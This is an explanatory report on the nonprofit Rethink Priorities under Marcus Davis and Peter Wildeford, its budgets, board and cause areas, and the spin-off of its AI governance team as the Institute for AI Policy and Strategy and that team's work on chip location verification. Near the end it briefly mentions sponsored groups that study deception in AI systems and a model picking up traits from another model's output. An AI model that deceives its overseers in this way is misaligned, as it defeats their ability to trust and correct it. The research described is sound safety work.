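# Rethink Priorities under Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that grew out of it

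## How did Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford build and run Rethink Priorities together?

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a nonprofit research organisation that studies how foundations, charities and governments could do more good with their money and effort. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford (Peter Hurford in older documents) founded it in January 2018 and led it together until July 2024, when Davis became its sole chief executive. By then it had grown from two people to more than 60 staff, with departments including animal welfare, global health and AI policy.

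RP grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Marcus Davis*, a profile on the movement's website, Davis calls it "a set of principles" and not "a set of answers". Its members group the world's problems into broad cause areas that a funder may choose to work on, such as global health, animal welfare or the risks of AI. By 2017, donors who cared about global health could turn to GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much they help per dollar, but donors in other areas had less guidance. The two founders were convinced that farmed and wild animals mattered a great deal, but they did not know which ways of helping them worked, or how to compare a long-shot grant with the fairly certain results of a GiveWell charity.

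Seven years later, Davis described the gap as a shortage of organisations doing "rigorous comparative analysis". That slightly simplifies what the founders said at the time. In their March 2018 launch post, *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, Hurford and Davis preferred finding new opportunities to ranking known ones, because they doubted they could persuade anyone about "the number one cause". RP's early comparisons were therefore mostly between ways of working on one problem. A team to compare the problems themselves came later.

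### The founders and their first sponsor

In 2017, Davis and Wildeford were working on global health, helping to set up an organisation that texted new parents in India reminders to vaccinate their children, as they recalled in *Five Years of Rethink Priorities*. Davis had run Effective Altruism Chicago and then co-founded Charity Science Health, where he analysed anti-poverty programmes and led the estimates of their cost-effectiveness. He also co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start nonprofits on neglected problems. Wildeford spent five years as a data scientist in industry and sat on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators. He forecasts as a hobby and, according to his Rethink Priorities staff profile, is among the top 20 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus.

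Wildeford had also co-founded Rethink Charity, and RP began as one of its projects. Davis worked on it full-time and Wildeford part-time. They gave themselves a six-month trial and promised to close within a year if the work had no discernible impact. Their first large subject was vaccines, chosen partly to learn how cost-effectiveness estimates go wrong. They estimated that developing and rolling out a typical vaccine costs between $18 and $7,000 per year of healthy life saved, and the work made them much warier of taking such figures literally.

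For its first two and a half years, RP had no charitable status of its own. It relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity lends a project its legal status and administration. In 2019, for example, a donor who wanted to fund RP's research on wild animals would have paid Rethink Charity, which could offer the tax advantages. Rethink Charity would have credited the money to RP's separate budget, still earmarked for wild animal research. Davis and Wildeford decided what research to do with the money, but Rethink Charity was the legal recipient and had to answer to the tax authorities for its use.

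The arrangement suited a project of two or three people, but by late 2019 RP had ten staff and accounted for a growing share of its sponsor's payroll and budget. Rethink Priorities (2019) announced that RP would leave its sponsor, citing in particular the practicalities of accepting donations. In July 2020 RP became a 501(c)(3) charity in its own right. Under US tax law, donors to such a charity can deduct their gifts, and in return the charity may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. Wildeford (2023) applied the election rule even to his informal advice. In *AMA*, a public question session, he listed charities he would give to and added that he also valued donations to political candidates, but would not solicit them because of 501(c)(3) law.

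RP later became a sponsor itself. In 2022 it set up a Special Projects team that handled hiring, payroll and other administration for young organisations, including Epoch, which studies trends in AI development, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems. The sponsored groups paid for this out of their own budgets. By 2024 the team was supporting ten projects with direct costs of $6.4 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

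### Two chief executives

Davis and Wildeford's titles changed over time, although Rethink Priorities' July 2024 announcement describes them as co-CEOs since 2018. At the end of 2018 the organisation listed both as "Lead Researcher". Each worked on strategy and oversaw research, while Wildeford still had a job at the software company DataRobot. He went full-time at Rethink Priorities in March 2020, by which point the two were co-executive directors. ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns, lists them as co-CEOs from the 2021 filing onwards. Their pay differed by no more than a few thousand dollars in 2020, 2021 and 2023. In 2022 Wildeford received $194,443 and Davis $133,753. The published figures do not include a reason for the difference.

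In the July 2023 question session, Peter Wildeford said that Davis ran global health and development, animal welfare, and worldview investigations (the team that compares cause areas). Wildeford ran AI governance and strategy, surveys and data analysis, and existential security, which at that time meant helping to launch projects against AI risk. Spending was split fairly evenly between them. The shares for each area in Rethink Priorities (2023) add up to about 56% of that year's spending for Davis's departments and about 42% for Wildeford's. Planned spending leaned slightly toward Wildeford's departments, which accounted for $7.9 million of the $15.1 million that RP said in July 2023 it needed through the end of 2024.

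Wildeford thought their temperaments balanced each other. He said Davis made the organisation "more deliberate and careful", at the risk of slowness, while Wildeford made it more visionary, at the risk of chaos. They had discussed several times whether one of them should be the sole CEO, but it had "never really made sense". Wildeford did not recommend shared leadership widely. He thought it suited two co-founders who have an equal claim to the job, both want it, complement each other, and can divide the work cleanly.

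One of the founders gave that description while the arrangement was still in force, to an audience he was also asking for donations. It is much clearer about who ran each department than about how the two made decisions. The public record does not show who had the last word when they disagreed, or how they divided money that no donor had earmarked. Abraham Rowe ran operations, which were in neither founder's portfolio. RP hired him in 2020 as director of operations and later made him chief operating officer.

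When RP became independent, it created a board of directors to provide "oversight, governance, and accountability". Rethink Priorities (2020) named Davis and four people from elsewhere in effective altruism as its members. Wildeford was not on the board, although he and Davis were equals as chief executives. Davis was also board president in the filings for 2020 to 2022, so he led the body that oversaw his own work as chief executive. Of the other four, Luisa Rodriguez had been an RP researcher, and Ozzie Gooen had co-founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which RP later sponsored. RP then added five directors with experience in finance, operations and its research areas. By the 2023 filing one of them, Nikolai Vetr, was president, and Davis remained on the board. How the board appraised either chief executive is not public.

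### From two people to more than sixty

The table sets RP's own figures for staff and spending beside the totals in its tax returns.

| Year | Staff | Spending, by RP's count | Revenue, tax return | Expenses, tax return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2 in January, 10 in December | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 10 | about $400,000 | – | – |
| 2020 | 16 | about $833,000 | $2.17m | $0.49m |
| 2021 | 28 | about $2.1m | $5.70m | $2.03m |
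| 2022 | 58 | about $7.5m | $12.76m | $7.73m |
| 2023 | 72 | about $11.4m | $20.90m | $14.33m |
| 2024 | more than 60 in July | – | $20.60m | $20.38m |

The two sets of numbers measure different things. RP's own total for 2023 leaves out what its sponsored projects spent, whereas the 2024 return counts sponsorship among RP's programmes. The 2020 return probably looks small because RP's money went through Rethink Charity for half the year. RP usually raises money in one year to spend in the next, so spending is a better guide to its size than revenue. The big jump in spending came in 2022. RP later wrote that it had "roughly tripled" that year, which is about right for spending, though its permanent staff only doubled.

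RP's mix of work also changed. In 2019, staff spent 80% of their research time on animals. In 2021, RP added a global health team, absorbed much of the research wing of the animal charity The Humane League, and began hiring for AI governance (Rethink Priorities, 2021). By 2023, animal welfare accounted for 29% of RP's $11.4 million in spending and AI governance for 23%. RP was spending roughly ten times as much on animals as in 2019, but its spending on other work had grown faster.

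Wildeford gave several reasons why RP had become so much larger than most organisations in the movement. Working on many causes gave it access to many sources of funding. Working remotely from the start and being willing to take chances on junior researchers widened the pool of applicants. The founders also wanted a big organisation and accepted the risk. When Rethink Priorities announced the change of leadership in July 2024, it reported "60+" staff, down from 72 the previous year. The AI governance team had by then taken its own name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which may explain part of the drop.

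### What RP said had gone wrong

In the summer of 2023, RP marked its fifth anniversary with a personal reflection by the founders and a longer organisational review. Both identify RP's "biggest early mistake" as starting projects without a credible plan for which decision-makers would use the results and how to reach them. In the review, RP admitted that it had relied on producing research and "hoping that it would be impactful just by existing". It had also put too little into measuring its influence, and had published less of what it measured than it had promised in 2018.

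The founders gave specific reasons for their failures. PriorityWiki, a 2018 attempt at a shared encyclopedia of research on priorities, needed a large volunteer effort that RP was badly placed to organise. A series on health economics, begun in 2020, stopped when the one person who could write it left. In 2019 they publicly assessed the case for funding one organisation, Donational, as part of a project called Rethink Grants. Wildeford and Davis still thought the quantitative work was rigorous, "perhaps even overdone", but almost nobody had wanted it. They had also dropped one of their founding principles, publishing quickly in small pieces, because an error does more harm once other people are moving millions of dollars based on an answer.

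RP's expansion in 2022 brought some problems. Its project management was not ready, and RP often could not predict when research would be finished. Operations were stretched, and staff surveys suggested that morale had slipped somewhat, though it was still high. The founders considered eight possible constraints on further growth, including talent, management and culture, and concluded that money was the tightest.

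Only 25% of RP's revenue was unrestricted, meaning RP could spend it as it saw fit. The rest was restricted to projects or areas stated by donors. The review acknowledged "heavy reliance on a few donors" and reported that RP had lost funding it had been promised. By Wildeford's tally, posted under the founders' reflection, *Five years of Rethink Priorities*, RP raised $10.7 million in 2022, with 40% coming from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, and 3% from individuals giving less than $100,000.

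### Did the five areas belong together?

RP opened the July 2023 session by listing five focus areas: animal welfare, global health and development, AI governance, existential security, and support for the communities working on these problems. The forum user lincolnq asked why one organisation should do all five, when they seemed to have "little in common" beyond being popular in effective altruism. Wildeford agreed that it was confusing and pointed to a longer answer he had given to someone else.

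The first reason for working in several areas was that nobody knew which mattered most, and RP had found it easier to build good teams in several than to work out which one deserved all its resources. Extra effort in any single area might also bring diminishing returns. Donors had tied much of the money to particular areas, so turning down a grant for one would not have freed money for another. Wildeford added that teams gained from shared staff and oversight, and that a broad organisation built up reputation and kept its options open.

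The point about money is the most important and the least flattering. It explains why RP would accept grants in five areas but doesn't show that the five belong together, and it leaves much of the choice to donors. Wildeford came close to conceding this when another user asked whether donors drove RP's priorities. He replied that RP had to "follow the money", and he worried that funding would steer it further towards particular areas than its own judgement of impact would. He also saw some good in this, as an outside check on RP's views. The case for shared services is stronger. Wildeford estimated that a year of a new researcher's work cost about $174,000 in total, including $59,000 for operations and management, and five small organisations would each have had to build those functions themselves. But breadth also had drawbacks, and RP had declined to be reviewed by Animal Charity Evaluators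 partly because it worried about how that group's audience would see an organisation with so many other interests.

One reader noticed that every reason on Wildeford's list favoured breadth, although RP had just decided to narrow part of its work. Earlier in the exchange, Wildeford had said that RP would now focus nearly all its longtermist work, which aims to protect the distant future, on AI. He and his colleagues judged the risk from AI to be unusually large and urgent, "even among other existential risks", and planned to revisit the decision in later years.

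## How did the AI governance team become a separate think tank?

Within months of deciding to concentrate its longtermist work on AI, RP gave its AI governance team its own website and a new name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS was a think tank but still legally part of RP. Two years later, RP said IAPS would become a separate legal entity in 2026.

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. By 2023 RP's AI Governance and Strategy team, which Wildeford oversaw, was spending about $2.6 million a year.

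### A new name in 2023

IAPS almost certainly dates from 2023, the year listed in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)*, an entry in Failure First's directory of AI safety organisations, though some directories give 2024. IAPS's launch post, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, mentions work the staff "have planned for 2024". RP was still presenting AI governance as one of its own focus areas in July 2023, so the new name probably dates from the second half of that year.

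The institute's mission was to reduce the risks of developing and using advanced AI. It planned to do this by producing research with concrete recommendations and by helping more people into careers in AI governance. It had three research teams and staff in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford.

The regulation team worked on US standards and legislation. It asked, for example, how a government should set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, and how officials could update the rules quickly without making them worse. It looked for lessons in how other industries are regulated. Another team studied relations between China and the West over AI, and possible international agreements on the most capable systems.

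The third team worked on compute governance, which means influencing AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, so governments can restrict them more easily than software. The team was studying what US export controls on AI chips had achieved and which changes to the rules or their enforcement would be practical.

IAPS also offered quick briefings when decision-makers needed them. RP's early projects had suffered because they had no clear user, but some of IAPS's work began at a user's request. Some of IAPS's work was never meant for publication, so outsiders can judge only part of it.

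### Under RP's sponsorship

RP announced the institute as its own creation. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* opens with "Rethink Priorities has launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy". By July 2024, RP was calling IAPS an "RP-sponsored think tank", which suggests more distance. RP already sponsored outside groups such as Epoch, but IAPS, unusually, had started as an RP department.

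IAPS explained on its governance page that RP was its fiscal sponsor and handled its operations, and that it was accountable to RP's board of directors. But IAPS chose its own research. In the launch notice, RP already described studies as driven by "their research agendas", meaning IAPS's.

RP was now the legal recipient of IAPS's grants, as Rethink Charity had once been for RP. If something went seriously wrong at IAPS, RP's board would have to deal with it, although RP had recruited that board to oversee a charity working on many causes.

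IAPS looked like an independent organisation to outsiders well before it was due to become one. When it sent policy advice to the White House in March 2025, it introduced itself as "a nonpartisan policy research nonprofit" without mentioning RP. The departmental budgets that RP published in late 2025 had no line for IAPS.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy, already a major funder of RP, also supported IAPS. It recommended one grant of $2,916,898 and another of $828,049, the second as a follow-up to support it had given in January 2024. The two grants total about $3.74 million, enough to cover roughly seventeen months of the AI governance team's spending at its 2023 rate. Both were for salaries and other running costs, including researcher development, so neither tied IAPS to a particular study.

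IAPS had refused money from for-profit organisations since its launch, which matters because it proposes rules for chipmakers and AI companies. By April 2026 the policy on its governance page was stricter, limiting funding to "non-profit philanthropic organizations and individual donors". IAPS also promised to turn down any money it believed might compromise its independence, which leaves the judgement to IAPS.

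The policy protects IAPS against one kind of pressure, but it doesn't limit how much money can come from a single foundation, and RP already depended heavily on a few donors. A foundation can influence a think tank without asking for any particular conclusion, by deciding which fields to fund and whether to renew a grant. Open Philanthropy made these grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so it had already decided that the subject deserved attention. General support for salaries gives researchers more freedom than a commissioned report would, but it also means that people could lose their jobs if one large donor stopped giving.

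### From researchers to Washington veterans

IAPS's early leadership is hard to reconstruct. The institute named no directors in its launch post, and later described Wildeford as a co-founder without naming the others. He was its Chief Advisory Executive in October 2024, when Jenny Marron joined as Director of Policy and Engagement.

Marron had worked at the White House National Security Council and, between 2010 and 2019, held several posts at the State Department, where she led teams working on conflict and on using data to monitor instability abroad. According to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron*, her job was to expand the institute's outreach and partnerships.

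Jenny Marron became Executive Director in the second half of 2025. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* also reports that Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer and that Amanda El-Dakhakhni became the director in charge of compute policy, with "an increasing focus on policy engagement". Zoe Williams took over day-to-day operations as Managing Director, and Renan Araujo became Director of Programs, responsible for events and for bringing new people into the field.

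IAPS later hired Leigh Nolan as Policy Director. She had spent 14 years in national security posts, most recently as a senior Department of Defense official responsible for keeping the department running in an emergency. In IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*, Marron called the role "pivotal to our mission".

IAPS changed how it described its purpose over the same period. At its launch it wrote about reducing risks. When Marron joined, Wildeford listed its goals as "safety, security, innovation, and American competitiveness". By March 2025 IAPS was telling the Trump administration that it shared "the President's vision for seeing AI as an opportunity for America", while still warning about future AI-enabled attacks and disruption to jobs. Some of this is probably tact, since a think tank that wants officials to act on its advice has to write in terms they care about. But its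 hiring shifted too, because IAPS was putting more of its effort into persuading the US government and needed people who had worked there.

### What IAPS produced

IAPS counted eight major reports in 2025 in its year-end letter to supporters, which is the fullest account of its work. One proposed "differential access", or giving defenders better access than attackers to AI systems with strong hacking abilities. Others dealt with the security of AI data centres, the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and the smuggling of AI chips into China. IAPS also studied how the US government could bring in AI security experts quickly in a crisis.

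IAPS also reported more than 40 media appearances and 10 new staff members. It chose 29 people for its AI Policy Fellowship from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. The number of applicants is good evidence that many people want to work in AI policy, but weaker evidence of how the fellowship affects those who get in.

In the same letter, IAPS made more ambitious claims about legislation. It wrote that two bills in Congress had incorporated its research: the Chip Security Act, on verifying where chips are, and Stop Stealing Our Chips, on rewarding whistleblowers. It also said the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its advice. IAPS did not explain how its work had reached the people who drafted the bills or the plan. On chip location, though, its recommendations can be compared with what Congress wrote.

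### From a report on chip location to a bill

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them in a third country and ship them on. Once a chip has left the factory, the government can't easily tell where it is. In April 2024, IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, on technology that might help locate chips.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Suppose a company exports chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of them a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of Singapore, because nothing travels faster than light. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, an answer would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer is much weaker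 evidence of the chip's location, since ordinary network delays could also explain it. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be, and keys that nobody can copy to another machine.

IAPS took the idea to the White House in March 2025, after the administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the government's standards agency work with industry on such features. It asked for a feasibility study of delay-based location checks and a trial registry of chips at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. IAPS argued that better tracking could also help American companies by making it safer to sell chips in places such as the Middle East. It also proposed that BIS use money from fines to reward people who report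 violations.

Two months later, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which went further than IAPS's March advice. IAPS had asked for a study of whether location checks would work, whereas the bill would make some form of tracking compulsory. The bill's supporters said the technology already existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, disagreed, and in March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. He had nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

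The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips it covers when companies export them. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had diverted a chip illegally, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible at the time. It could be a location check of the kind IAPS had studied, or a periodic inspection of the data centre, with no new technology in the chip.

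In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argued that periodic inspections might give a smuggler time to move evidence, so inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. She also thought the deadlines were too long and suspected that industry pressure had lengthened them since the 2025 version. Rehman says she has no legal background, but her point about inspections doesn't require one.

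IAPS can reasonably claim to have influenced the bill, though not to have written its central requirement. It had published on the subject a year before the bill appeared, and had raised it with the White House two months before. But another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, had also published a report on secure chips, which Aarne co-wrote, in January 2024. And the committee's text does not commit the government to the method that IAPS wanted to test.

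Other events have since done more to move the bill forward. In July 2026, a push to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill prompted a protest from China, which *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported. In November, a national security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave all three measures new momentum, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

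On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law, but as of 4 December it had not. The version Faisal described would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia had already begun to act on its own, announcing that week that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software.

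Stop Stealing Our Chips is not one of the three measures, and its current status is unclear. Its whistleblower programme closely matches what IAPS proposed to the White House.

### Why separate, and has it happened?

In late 2025, a reader asked RP why its AI team had left and why RP now wanted to start another. RP replied that both organisations thought they "could be more impactful" apart, for several reasons including "different operational support needs". The claim about impact explains very little, since a charity could say the same of almost any decision. The operational reason is more informative, but RP did not say what those needs were.

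RP described IAPS's work as "DC-centered AI policy", which suggests another reason for the split. An institute that hires former defence officials and briefs congressional offices needs different support from a research group that studies shrimp welfare or vaccine costs. There may also have been a legal reason, although RP did not mention one. While IAPS was part of RP, any lobbying it did would have counted towards the limit on RP's lobbying as a charity.

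RP listed the "upcoming spin-out" and changing US compliance rules among the things that had put extra demands on its operations staff in 2025. It planned to complete the separation in 2026 and to build a smaller AI strategy team for work outside Washington policy.

There is no public confirmation that the separation is complete. The latest evidence is from April 2026, when IAPS still described itself as fiscally sponsored by RP and accountable to RP's board.

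## Why did Rethink Priorities move to one CEO, and what has Davis done since?

On 17 July 2024, Rethink Priorities announced that Davis was now its sole chief executive. Wildeford would stay to work on AI projects and remain Chief Advisory Executive at IAPS. RP said the change followed discussions of its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI.

Wildeford's interests are the easiest of these reasons to follow. He said the new structure let him concentrate on "the areas where I feel best suited to have an impact", and a year earlier he was also running other departments. Nikolai Vetr, the board's president, said the structure reflected RP's "recent growth", but this explains less, because RP had grown under two chief executives and Vetr did not say why it now needed only one. RP also did not say which developments in AI it had in mind.

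RP also didn't say how the board made the decision, who first proposed it, or whether anyone considered another structure. Wildeford had dismissed the idea of a sole CEO a year earlier, and neither founder has publicly explained what changed. The shorter notice that RP posted on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments, so nobody asked them there.

### The team around Davis

Carolyn Footitt became RP's permanent chief operating officer in 2025. According to Rethink Priorities, she had earlier been acting director of Special Projects, the team that runs its sponsorship programme. By April 2026, RP's staff page listed Kieran Greig as President, a staff post separate from Vetr's presidency of the board. Greig helped write the plan for 2026 and answers donors' questions about RP's overall strategy, but how he and Davis divide the leadership is not public.

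David Moss is Principal Research Director, John Firth runs global health and development, and Daniela Waldhorn runs animal welfare. The page lists Wildeford only as "Co-Founder". Of the departments he used to run, surveys is still at RP and AI governance has become IAPS. Existential security is no longer a department, though Special Projects still helps new organisations get started.

In RP's annual plan, Davis (2025), writing with Greig and two other colleagues, described some of the strain of his first full year as sole CEO. A few people took extended leave, and some projects ran late because RP was short of capacity. Preparing for IAPS to leave gave the operations staff more work. The animal welfare team struggled to find specialised contractors. The global health team had more requests than it could handle and hired three researchers.

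RP did not say how much the change of leadership contributed to the delays. It had also struggled to predict when research would be finished while it had two chief executives in 2022, so the delays are weak evidence against having only one.

### Davis's case for comparing causes

Davis grew up in a run-down flat on the south side of Chicago, across the street from an eight-bedroom mansion. In his mid-twenties he realised that his family had still been richer than at least 80% of the world. In his profile on the effective altruism website, Davis says he learned about GiveWell from the philosopher Peter Singer's book *Practical Ethics*. He believes that anyone who can help others with only a trivial sacrifice has "a moral obligation" to do so.

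Davis wants RP to help donors compare global health, which is GiveWell's subject, with animal welfare and the risks of AI. This requires a common scale, and it is difficult to decide how much an animal's welfare should count. An animal's welfare range is roughly how good or bad its experiences can be. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, cited an estimate by RP's Bob Fischer that a shrimp's welfare range is 8% of a human's. Grilo thought one millionth was also a reasonable guess, based on the number of neurons.

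Improving the lives of a million shrimp would do as much good as the same improvement for 80,000 people if Fischer's figure is right, or for one person if Grilo's is. RP told Grilo in January 2026 that it had no work scheduled on the question but might take it up later in the year.

Davis accepts that such comparisons are very uncertain. A July 2025 post listed under his forum account, Marcus_A_Davis, argued that readers should be less sure which cause deserves priority, because the philosophical arguments are unsettled. RP has tried to make its advice useful to people who disagree. Its Moral Parliament tool lets donors enter their own moral views and see how projects compare.

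The founders of Rethink Priorities (RP) were wary of ranking causes in 2018, but in May 2026 RP launched the Cross-Cause Fund. It pools donations and divides them between funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). RP sets the split with a model that includes moral weights, attitudes to risk and how much to discount future benefits. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round allocated more than $700,000.

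One reader of the launch post by Rethink Priorities worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. By the reader's count, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and nobody had a special interest in global health. The reader had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, which is a rough method. But the concern is serious, because where evidence is as thin as it is for shrimp, researchers' prior views could easily affect the numbers they choose.

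### Working early on neglected subjects

Davis also argues that RP can do the most good by studying subjects before many others do. His main examples are digital consciousness (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. In 2025, RP developed a model that assesses AI systems under many theories of consciousness, and a centre at New York University held a workshop on it. RP also produced what it described as the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. Its animal welfare team coordinated the main organisations working on farmed insects.

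A small research team plausibly has more influence where few others are working, but RP cannot yet show how much its own early work has achieved. It mainly reports what it produced and the immediate effects, and in late 2025 it was still developing a system to measure later effects. The founders had admitted a similar weakness in 2023.

Donors also limit how far Davis can follow this strategy. RP expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026, all from donations given for that purpose. The global health team worked mainly as a consultancy in 2025, completing 12 commissioned projects and spending only 5–10% of its time on research it chose itself. It hoped to raise that share to 20% in 2026. Davis therefore asked especially for unrestricted donations, which had paid for the early work on digital consciousness and animals' moral weights.

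### What the budget leaves out

Davis put RP's core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million, assuming no growth, and said RP could productively use at least $9.3 million. The larger figure is the total RP thought its departments could usefully raise by the end of 2026, including $2.5 million for core operations and $2 million for the team that compares causes. Some of it would probably go into reserves, because RP tries to keep at least a year's funding on hand for each area.

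Both figures exclude IAPS, so they overstate how much RP has shrunk. The 2026 budget is about a third smaller than the $11.4 million RP spent in 2023, but only about 15% smaller excluding the AI governance team's share of that spending. Even that comparison is rough, because it compares planned spending with actual spending. RP had 72 staff in 2023, and its April 2026 page listed 42 besides Wildeford, but nobody from IAPS.

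The tax returns are even less comparable with the plan. RP's 2024 expenses were nearly three times the 2026 core budget, but they included sponsored projects, which Davis left out of the core budget because they cover their own costs. Those projects expected to spend another $7.7 million in 2025. That figure may include some or all of IAPS's spending, since RP listed IAPS among the nine projects its sponsorship team supported that year.

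However, the 180 research outputs RP reported for 2025 include IAPS's, while its core budget excludes IAPS's costs. A donor who divided the budget by the number of outputs would therefore overestimate RP's productivity.

### A second AI team

The AI Strategy team that RP planned for 2026 would study how to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to radically change society. It would look for important work that nobody was doing, write short briefings for funders and governments, and help start new organisations. One possibility was a project to help AI companies share information about risks.

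RP asked for $270,000 to employ two researchers for a year, or $525,000 for a team of four with money for travel and workshops. Even the larger sum was about a fifth of what the first AI team had spent in 2023. At the end of September 2025, RP had $15,000 set aside for the new team.

MHR, the forum user who had asked why the first team left, also asked why RP was a good place for another. Davis replied that there was "plenty of other work on AI" outside Washington policy. He thought RP might have an advantage in helping new groups start and in exploring new areas of research. When another user asked how the team fitted with IAPS, kierangreig pointed to a recent comment that addressed the question (*kierangreig's Quick takes*, 2025).

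Davis is right that AI work extends well beyond Washington, but the two organisations' work could still overlap. RP planned for the new team to produce research on AI governance and policy for governments and others, which is close to what IAPS does. A review that RP commissioned from Michael Dickens favoured the kind of work Davis was leaving to others. Dickens thought policy advocacy was more neglected than policy research, and two of his four top project ideas were talking to policymakers about existential risk and drafting legislation. The views were his own, and he had spent three months on the review with no background in policy. Some of the advocacy he favoured could also count towards RP's lobbying limit.

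RP began looking for analysts in November 2025, and in January 2026 it advertised for someone to lead the team. According to the job advert, Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, the role paid between $120,000 and $200,000 and included leading the fundraising. A $200,000 salary alone would have used nearly three-quarters of the $270,000. Applications closed on 8 February. In April, RP's staff page showed nobody with AI strategy in their job title, and it is unclear whether anyone took the job.

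RP's research on AI minds is better documented in 2026. RP advertised for a *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)* in its department that compares causes, with applications open until 12 June. The initiative continues the work on digital consciousness and plans to test how willing AI systems are to take risks, and whether they take more risks when dealing with other risk-taking AI agents.

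### The AI projects RP sponsors

By the end of 2025, RP had supported 15 outside projects with total direct costs of $19.7 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. The same page lists Epoch and Apollo Research, two of the best-known AI groups, as previously sponsored. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected demand for its safety work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. RP was still sponsoring Truthful AI in November 2025, the latest confirmed date. Truthful AI studies deception in language models and contributed to research showing that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to them. Its director, Owain Evans, credited RP with helping it hire quickly and with maintaining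 his visa. RP's other projects at that time included the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which teaches law and policy courses, and the Centre for AI Security and Access, which works on sharing advanced AI safely with poorer countries.

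## What has Wildeford done in AI policy, and what does he argue?

Wildeford concentrated on AI, while Davis kept RP working across causes. He was already Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS, which he had co-founded, when he stopped being RP's co-CEO in July 2024. In the second half of 2025 he became Chief Strategy Officer of IAPS, which said the post would let him guide its "long-term vision and strategic research priorities". By 13 May 2026 he was Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a Washington advocacy organisation, according to his profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

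In both of his posts at IAPS, Wildeford worked on advice and strategy while others managed the institute. He was still there at the end of 2025, and his newsletter biography still placed him there in early 2026, according to Reletter's directory entry for *The Power Law*. He probably changed jobs between then and mid-May, unless the biography was out of date. His reasons are not public, though the new job gives him more freedom to lobby.

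### An organisation set up to lobby

AIPN is a 501(c)(4), a US tax status for "social welfare" nonprofits, while IAPS is a research institute inside a charity. A 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without a charity's limits, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

AIPN wants Congress to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, and for superintelligence, which would far surpass human ability. It worries most that humans could lose control of such systems. In 2025 it was lobbying for better security at data centres and for rules requiring AI developers to disclose more about their most advanced models.

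Much of this work takes place over dinner. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, AIPN's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, reported more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress in a year. Each lasted one to three hours, and about half were with each party.

Daniel Colson was AIPN's Executive Director at the time. Mark Beall, formerly the Pentagon's first AI policy director, handled relations with Congress and the Trump administration. Thomas Larsen guided policy and legislative strategy. He had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Wildeford's job sounds similar to Larsen's, but it is unclear whether he replaced Larsen.

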